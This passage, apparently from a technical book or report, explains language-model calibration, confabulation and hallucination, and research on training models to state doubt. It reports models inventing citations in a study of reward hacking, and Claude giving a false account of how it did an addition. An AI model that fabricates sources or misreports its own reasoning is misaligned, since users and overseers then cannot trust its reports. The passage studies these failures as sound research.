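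When only the mix of questions has changed, the developer can sometimes reweight the log. For example, if disk faults have risen from a tenth of cases to half, counting each logged disk fault more heavily will correct for the change, provided the log contains enough of them. But if a software update has changed how often the model's advice works, the log is out of date, and reweighting old cases won't reveal the change.

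Even when conditions stay the same, a model's confidence can match its accuracy overall but not within subgroups. Suppose the model reports 80% confidence on 100 disk faults and is right about 95 of them, and reports 80% on 100 network faults and is right about 65. Overall it is right 160 times out of 200, so the ECE is zero and Platt scaling will leave the 80% unchanged. An agent that requires 75% confidence will act on every network fault, although its true chance of success is only 65%. Correcting each group separately would solve this, but someone has to identify the groups first, and each correction has fewer logged cases to fit.

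Calibration can depend on language. On a translated multiple-choice test, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages, stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for token probabilities. A developer who measured calibration only in English would miss this difference.

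### What miscalibration costs at a threshold

How much a calibration error matters depends on the agent's confidence threshold for answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and abstaining earns 0, which makes *t* the right threshold. An answer with a true chance *r* of being right then earns (*r* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) points on average. If a model states 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time, it will answer when the threshold is between 70% and 95%, and lose points on average.

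| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Score the agent expects | Score it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.90 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | +0.50 | −2.00 |

In the first row, the agent expects too high a score but still makes the right decision, because 95% and 70% are both above the threshold. The error changes the decision only when the threshold lies between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the loss then grows quickly with the penalty. Underconfidence can also lower the score. If o3 had stated 76% confidence on every reading question and been right 98% of the time, an agent with a 90% threshold would abstain on all of them and forgo about 0.8 points per question.

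The same calculation works on the results from Sánchez, who also ran the test with the relevant files hidden among many irrelevant ones. Suppose an agent uses an answer only if the model is at least 90% confident in it, and the agent loses 9 points for each wrong answer.

| Model and folder | Answers used | Right | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, relevant files only | 97 | 92 | +47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant files only | 123 | 102 | −87 |
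| Fable 5, all files | 81 | 72 | −9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all files | 118 | 96 | −102 |

Among the answers that the agent used, GPT-5.6 Sol had more right ones in both conditions, but it still scored far worse because it also had many more wrong ones. Fable 5's confidence was good enough for this threshold with a tidy folder but not with a cluttered one, where its accuracy on these answers fell from 95% to 89%. (The totals are rough, since a penalty of 9 magnifies every mistake by the grader, and three attempts at 41 questions are not 123 independent tests.)

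Recalibration would stop GPT-5.6 Sol's losses, but only by lowering nearly all its confidence figures to around 83%. The agent would then use none of the model's answers and score 0, unless the small differences between the original figures carry some information about which answers are correct.

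## What is confabulation, and why do language models do it?

Some patients with brain damage describe events that never happened, sincerely and in detail, and nothing in what they say shows that a memory is missing. Doctors call this confabulation, and neurologists have known about it since the late nineteenth century. AI researchers have borrowed the word for a similar failure in language models. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about a folder of financial documents, it gave wrong answers with nearly the same confidence as right ones.

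### Patients who remember what never happened

A typical case, from *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease*, is a patient who claims to have spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was in hospital the whole time. These patients don't intend to deceive. They feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. Some also act on their false memories. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* mentions patients who set off by train for a job they had when they were young.

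An old explanation of confabulation is that patients fill gaps in their memory to avoid embarrassment. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites evidence against it. Confabulating patients who are asked what they did on 13 March 1985 say they don't know, as healthy people do. They seem to confabulate mainly on questions that a healthy person could answer.

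Healthy people also invent things, especially reasons. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then pointed to matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left half had not seen the snow, but when they asked about the shovel, he replied at once that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

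Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found something similar in 2005 in people with no brain damage. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand, and then asked them to explain their choice. Most people missed the swap, and some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

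The philosopher William Hirstein argued in *Brain Fiction* (2005) that confabulation requires two failures. One process produces an unsupported claim, and then a checking process, which he places largely in the frontal lobes, fails to reject it. On his definition, people confabulate when they sincerely and confidently make a claim, true or false, that they don't know is poorly grounded but should.

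The evidence for a failed check is mixed. Several researchers have blamed confabulation on a failure to monitor what memory produces, an explanation listed in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*. But *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that patients who act on their confabulations did no worse on tests of planning and self-control than equally forgetful patients who don't confabulate. If a check has failed in these patients, it is probably a specialised one.

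### How far the comparison with models holds

Hirstein's account describes the form of a language model's failure quite well, since ordinary text generation has no separate step that compares a sentence with evidence. His definition fits less well because it requires a sincere belief, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs.

Models also fail on questions that confabulating patients handle normally. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. A patient who says "I don't know" when asked about a day in 1985 would presumably say the same about a stranger's birthday.

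The causes differ too. A patient has lost an ability that most people have, whereas a model has to acquire it in training. The comparison therefore helps in recognising the failure, but studying brain damage probably won't help developers much in fixing it.

### Hallucination, confabulation and lying

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. The term is slightly unfortunate, because a human hallucination is a false perception, and a model that invents a birthday hasn't perceived anything. Confabulation, in the broad sense, means making a claim without support, whether or not the claim is true. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right date by luck, it would have confabulated without hallucinating. Conversely, a model that accurately repeats a mistake from a usually reliable reference book states a falsehood, but one with some support.

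| Term | Must the statement be false? | What else does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes | That it sounds plausible |
| Confabulation, broad sense | No | That support is missing and nothing shows it |
| Confabulation, narrow sense | Yes | That the answer changes arbitrarily between samples |
| Lie | No | That the speaker believes it false and means to mislead |

Farquhar and colleagues use the narrow sense in their work on semantic entropy. It includes Kalai's three birthdays but excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as those caused by a common misconception in its training text or a systematic flaw in its reasoning. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes that such consistent errors can escape detectors that rely on agreement between samples.

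### Why learning from true statements produces false ones

Kalai and colleagues offer the best-known explanation of why models hallucinate. They argue that the first phase of training leads models to make false statements even if the training text contains none, and that later training doesn't eliminate these errors because developers reward guessing. A revised version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

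The argument about the first phase starts with an easier task than writing, which is to judge whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, all of them valid, and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can take this test. Let |*V*| be the number of possible valid statements and |*E*| the number of possible false ones. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, and "false" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

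rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures a limited kind of calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The proof has two cases, one for each way to fail the test. If a false statement passes as valid, the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model must sometimes write it. If a valid statement fails, the model gives some of the training text a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. When δ is small, about the same share of the model's own output must also consist of statements with probabilities that low. Few of these statements are valid, and each is so improbable that together they make up little of that output, so most of it must be false. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

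For birthdays, every true date has 364 false alternatives, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. The first phase of training also keeps δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict the text better just by multiplying the probabilities of everything above the threshold by a constant. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

The formula doesn't depend on how the model works inside, and it covers errors other than forgotten facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count even though no facts are missing. A related model that spelled the word out first got the right answer, 1.

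### Facts that appear only once

The argument gives a number for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Single mentions then make up 20% of the total.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training text are about people who appear there only once. Alan Turing found that this share estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source would be about someone who hasn't appeared at all. So if users' questions resemble the training text, about 20% of them will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If the model answers these questions with a date, as the text does, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, which makes about 19.9% of all its answers false.

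Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can't do much better, whatever the training method. With *s* for the share of single mentions and *N* for the number of statements, the rate of false answers is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

*s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

In the example this is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is close to zero. With only 1,000 statements, the third term alone would exceed 2 and the formula would guarantee nothing.

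The number of people mentioned only once matters because it indicates how many other people the text left out. The model does not necessarily get the people mentioned once wrong, since a large model may memorise their dates.

Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. But it would be a poor model of ordinary text, because people seldom write "I don't know" in place of a fact such as a birthday. Later training could in principle teach a language model to answer "I don't know".

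### Why guessing survives later training

Developers choose and improve models largely by their scores on benchmarks, and most benchmarks count only right answers. Because "I don't know" scores zero, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher on average than an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know", even if each guess has only a small chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam.

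A survey of ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA for science, SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam, found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

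Some evaluators explicitly encourage guessing. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. SimpleQA marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, to test whether models decline to answer when unsure. But Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes runs on a revised version whose prompt tells the model that this is "a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty.

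OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint, compares two of the company's models on the original SimpleQA. The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. The last three rows below apply different penalties to its figures, with 1 point for a right answer.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
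| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Average score, no penalty | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Average score, 1 point off per error | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Average score, 3 points off per error | −0.56 | −2.01 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors as the newer model. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. If the penalty were a full point, even the newer model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

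Kalai and colleagues don't think that extra tests for hallucination will help much while hundreds of ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. They propose changing those benchmarks so that each question states the penalty for an error and the resulting confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty were hidden, developers could keep disagreeing about how large it should be, because its size would determine whether a model that abstains often outscores one that guesses more. When the question states the penalty, a single model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

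The *Nature* version includes an experiment on this proposal. According to the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the researchers gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. They also tested asking each question twice and abstaining if the answers disagreed. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, according to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026). But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still scored below a model that always abstains.

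### Does rewarding guesses really cause the problem?

The statistical argument about the first phase of training is a proof, but the claim about later training is a causal hypothesis with weaker evidence.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a version of it on citations. He put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models. Three had gone through only the first phase of training, and the other nine were later versions of those three. Some prompts asked only the question, and others also asked for at least two citations. The table gives the estimated probability that an answer contained an invented citation or one that didn't support the claim.

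| | Question only | Question with request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| After the first phase only | 9% | 1% |
| After later training | 34% | 74% |

Asking for citations made later-stage models far worse, while asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect. This fits the explanation that training rewarded answers for looking well sourced. However, that explanation also led Naboulsi to predict that later training would raise the rate of false citations most for real but obscure sources, and it didn't. He concludes that the explanation is possible but unproven, because models that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations when asked. The first-phase models' low rates aren't evidence of honesty, because those models rarely cited anything.

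Whatever the cause, the result matters to anyone building a record of epistemic status, because an agent that asks a language model to fill in the "evidence" field for repair C is making much the same request as Naboulsi's second prompt.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a language model continues patterns in text without representing the world or being able to detect when it lacks support, so changing the reward can't stop it from inventing things. They add that it must always produce some continuation.

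That last point is true but harmless, since "I don't know" is itself a continuation. Their stronger claim is that nothing inside the model could indicate when to write those words. The evidence is against this, at least in its absolute form. Before anyone asks Gemma for a confidence number, it has already stored a signal that affects the number it gives, and probes can often separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov also cite their own experiments, in which an external program prevented every false answer by checking each claim against a structured database and blocking any that failed. The experiments are good evidence for external checks where a suitable database exists, but they can't show that training is useless. The external program resembles the database program that Kalai and colleagues themselves describe.

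*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that a system in an unbounded world will meet situations that its past couldn't prepare it for, so caution can't eliminate error. Error does seem unavoidable, since a system can be wrong about which questions it can answer as well as about the answers. But an agent that runs B after 90 successes in 100 trials and sees it fail has not confabulated, because its belief had support and its record showed how much.

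Another objection is commercial. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of questions would lose its users. That may be true, and it might keep companies from adopting the remedy, but it doesn't show that the remedy wouldn't work. The objection is also weaker for an agent that repairs servers, because its owner suffers the consequences of every wrong repair.

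Moon's own experiments show that a model may abstain more without following the stated rule. He tested twelve versions of four small open models. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, the models barely compared it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

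These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the four large models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the threshold. Kalai and colleagues could also reply that they want developers to train models against such benchmarks, not just reword the prompts for existing ones. But a benchmark that reported only abstention rates would have made Moon's models look careful.

### The "can't answer" circuit and familiar names

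Researchers have also looked inside models to find where signs of uncertainty are lost. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of the model with an approximation made of simpler units, called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then checked what the features do by strengthening or suppressing them in the original model.

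Researchers found a group of features in Claude that are active by default and promote the reply "I can't answer that". Other features, called "known answer" features, suppress this default when a prompt contains a name that the model has learned a lot about. So when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answers "basketball". When someone asks about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said, fairly consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

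This suggests how some hallucinations arise without any tampering. A name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model has little information about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about one of their less famous colleagues, it declined. Familiarity with a name is usually a fair sign that the model has relevant information about the topic, but it doesn't show that the model has the particular fact the user wants.

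A model could make the same mistake with "Repair C". If C involves a popular program, the program's name may suppress the model's default refusal even though the model has learned nothing about whether C fixes this fault. The finding comes from one model and a handful of prompts, so it is uncertain how many hallucinations it explains.

### Commitment builds early and doubt arrives late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined more models but a narrower kind of failure. They gave ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, both answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included questions whose answers nobody knows and reading exercises whose text didn't contain the answer.

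Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any token that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer rather than abstain, and the margin's sign matched the model's behaviour 97.6% of the time.

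The margin was higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, with an average discrimination score of 0.81. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models answered those.

The margin is roughly a sum of contributions from a model's many components, so the researchers could look for the ones responsible. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One training run also pushed every gate to open, and a separate run pushed every gate to close. A component whose gate stayed open despite the push to close must promote answering, and one whose gate stayed closed despite the push to open must promote abstention. Typically, only about 5% of components fell into either group.

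The components that promote answering were mostly in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention were mostly in later ones. The margin in favour of answering tended to rise through the first 80% of a model's layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. It then dropped sharply in the cases that ended in abstention. On this account, the model hallucinates because the components that promote abstention act late and too weakly to reverse the margin that has built up.

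The researchers tested the account by amplifying components. A tenfold increase in the strength of those that promote answering almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but strengthening those that promote abstention never eliminated wrongful answers, even with a 1,000-fold increase.

Two of their results fit this explanation less well. When they removed the components that promote answering, the models became more likely to answer. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That is plausible, but it makes the label "answer-promoting" too simple. The models also didn't lean towards answering overall. They wrongly answered about 30% of the unanswerable test questions and wrongly abstained on 32% of the answerable ones. Too little doubt can't explain the wrong abstentions. The models seem to have used their information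 poorly both in deciding to answer and in deciding to abstain.

A small classifier trained on the same components made the right choice between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. It also did better than the models on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on.

This finding and that of Lindsey and colleagues may both be right. They appear to conflict, because Claude's default was to refuse and these models build up towards an answer, but the experiments used different models, questions and methods. In both, the model processes information that favours abstaining and then answers anyway. Nguyen and colleagues tested only questions with no available answer, so their study can't show whether the same components are involved when a model gets an ordinary question wrong.

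### A false account of an addition

Like the man with the shovel, models also give plausible reasons that don't match what produced their answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

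The answer was right, and the school method is a valid way to reach it, but Claude's claim to have used that method was false. Claude presumably learned to add by getting sums right, and learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match the method it used.

This is a problem for records that store reasons, such as those of a truth maintenance system. If the agent asks a language model afterwards why it recommended repair C, the justification the agent stores may have played no part in the recommendation. Withdrawing that justification later would then be pointless, and the real basis for the recommendation might turn out to be wrong without anyone noticing. A log of the files the agent opened and the tests it ran is more reliable, because the software can write it without asking the model. Reasoning that a model writes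 before its answer falls in between, because the answer can draw on it but may also depend on things the model never wrote down.

### When is doubt missing, and when is it only unused?

Suppose the model's advice to use repair C has no support. Whether the agent could have detected this depends on why the support is missing.

| Why the advice lacks support | Is there a sign of doubt in the model? | What could reveal it |
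|---|---|---|
| The training text never covered C | Usually, because the answers vary | Sampling the model again |
| The agent's question leaves out something essential | Often, but too weak to stop the answer | A classifier that reads the model's activations |
| The training text repeated a popular mistake about C | Not in the samples, which agree | Possibly a probe, or a better source |
| C stopped working after last week's update | No | A trial on an actual server |

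In the first row, the model does not know the fact and is uncertain of its answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, which was clear evidence that it was guessing. Each reply on its own looked like knowledge, so an agent that stores only one reply loses that evidence.

The popular mistake is harder to classify. On common misconceptions, probes separated right answers from wrong ones much better than repeated sampling did, so the model's activations may contain doubt that its answers don't show. But probes learn from answers already marked right or wrong, so they may have learned to recognise popular mistakes rather than the model's own doubt. The same reservation applies to the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained.

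In the last row, the model's training ended before the update. Its answers could agree perfectly and its activations could look just as they do for sound advice, and C would still fail. Rewarding the model for honest doubt would not help with this particular fact, although a model could learn to be generally wary of advice that goes out of date. The agent's only warning is the entry "no trials, one language model's reply", which the agent's software wrote.

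## Can models be trained to report doubt and to hold back?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers teach models to guess by rewarding only right answers. If they are right, a different reward might teach models to be more honest. The usual way to train a reasoning model gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. Stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so a model isn't penalised for always writing "100%".

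Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make confidence part of the score. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence figure *q*. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it then receives

reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

An answer given with 95% confidence scores almost the full point if it is right and loses 0.90 points if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01 points.

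### Why honesty pays under this reward

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. The average reward for stating *q* is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets its highest average score, *p*², by stating the true probability. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If repair B has a 90% chance of working and C has 60%, recommending B with 90% confidence scores 0.81 on average, and recommending C with 60% confidence scores 0.36. Recommending C with 95% confidence lowers its average score to 0.24.

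The point for a right answer is essential because the squared error alone would favour nonsense. An answer with an honest 50% confidence would lose 0.25 points on average, while a nonsense answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could teach a model to give such nonsense answers. Under RLCR, nonsense with 0% confidence still earns 0, but an honest attempt averages at least 0.

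Not every honest scoring rule can replace the squared error. The logarithmic score gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, and a model also gets its best average by stating the true probability. But when a point for correctness is added, an honest answer earns

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, so the model would do better to write nonsense whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight lowers this cut-off but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty's slope grows without limit near zero. Squared error does not create this incentive.

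### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions, including maths, science and trivia.

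| | Ordinary training | Ordinary training plus a separate classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: discrimination | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar sets: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar sets: discrimination | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

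A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the figures in the first column, a gap of 37 points with 63% of answers right and 46 points with 54% right. So after ordinary training, the model's stated confidence carried practically no information.

RLCR's confidence scores partly separate right answers from wrong ones, but the fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 makes the improvement look larger than it is. A model that stated 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer would also have almost no calibration error. Its Brier score would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. Most of the gain on HotpotQA therefore came from learning the average success rate, and a smaller part from separating right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities of the ordinarily trained model's answers separated them slightly better than RLCR on HotpotQA (0.72) but less well on unfamiliar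 questions (0.60).

An average gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still too large for an agent that relies on a threshold. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one of these questions, the model's confidence in answers that couldn't all be right often added up to more than 100%.

The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

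### Models that start with too few confidence figures

RLCR can reinforce only the confidence figures that a model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled answers to maths questions from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses had confidence below 50%. The figures for wrong answers were also concentrated at the top of the scale.

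This matters because training adjusts each figure in proportion to how often the model writes it. If a model writes "95%" in 99 responses out of 100, training barely strengthens "40%", however much better that figure would score. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its discrimination didn't improve. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

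The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of confidence figures before the reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. For a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, which still average 60%. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target. It learns only the confidence figure from the wrong responses, so that it doesn't learn to imitate bad reasoning. On 16 sets of questions, this preparation improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed about the same.

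### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to reduce the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar questions. Their model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the squared difference between the two confidence figures grows. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls as the square of the confidence in the reasoning grows. Qwen3-8B trained this way on maths had a calibration error of 0.17 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.22 after RLCR. On maths itself the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.16.

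This reward does not check the reasoning, though. A model that reasons well but makes a mistake in the last line is penalised as much for its confidence in the reasoning as one that reasons badly throughout. The extra penalties also mean that a model no longer maximises its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports 40% confidence. Some of the improvement may come from this push towards lower confidence, which helps a model that starts out overconfident.

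### Marking doubt before the answer

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions. For a stated confidence *q*, the reward was 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward in another notation. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Reporting the average success rate for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model learned considerably more than that average.

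They also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it, so using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The system then used a probe of the model's activations around the marker to determine whether to search for more information. It searched on 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% before training, and 83% of its searches were for answers that were wrong.

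This helps the repair agent because the model reports its doubt before it settles on C, while it can still look something up. The training also appeared to raise accuracy, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but that may have little to do with doubt, because only 59% of responses ended with an answer in the required form before training, and nearly all did afterwards.

Guo and colleagues conclude from the model's activations that training it to state its confidence mostly brings out a signal it already had. If so, the value of the training depends on what that signal measures.

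### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) found that ten fairly small open models could learn to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering and without written reasoning. A probe read the prediction from the model's activations, and training adjusted both the probe and a small set of added weights in the model.

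Multiple-choice questions let the researchers calculate accuracy and consistency exactly. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the option probabilities, so consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one.

| Probabilities of the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
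|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

A prediction that tracks accuracy would be very different in the first two rows. A prediction that tracks consistency would be the same.

Yax and colleagues trained every model five times on each of five sets of questions, two of which were versions of other sets with more answer options. They tested the models on whole topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, that they had kept out of the training data. Before training, the models' written confidence was essentially unrelated to their accuracy (correlation 0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73. Some of that gain may come from reading confidence with a probe instead of using the number the model wrote.

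For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted accuracy on medical questions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with actual accuracy (0.81). The predictions were about right for questions that the model reliably got right, but far too high for many that it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

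Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference depended less on arithmetic itself than on how closely the test resembled the training. The arithmetic models were trained on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication, then tested on easy multiplication. Ophthalmology is much less similar to other branches of medicine. So they tested every model on all five sets. Models trained on arithmetic still tracked accuracy better than consistency on arithmetic, but they tracked consistency better on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency better on all five sets.

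The same pattern held for individual questions. For each of 38,581 test questions, the researchers measured its average distance in meaning from the 100 most similar training questions. As this distance grew, the predictions moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The consistency signal is therefore not just a copy of the option probabilities that the model computes at the end.

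Yax and colleagues compare consistency to looking inward, which a model can do for any question. Tracking accuracy is more like being an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions and remembers which kinds it gets wrong.

### Errors made confidently

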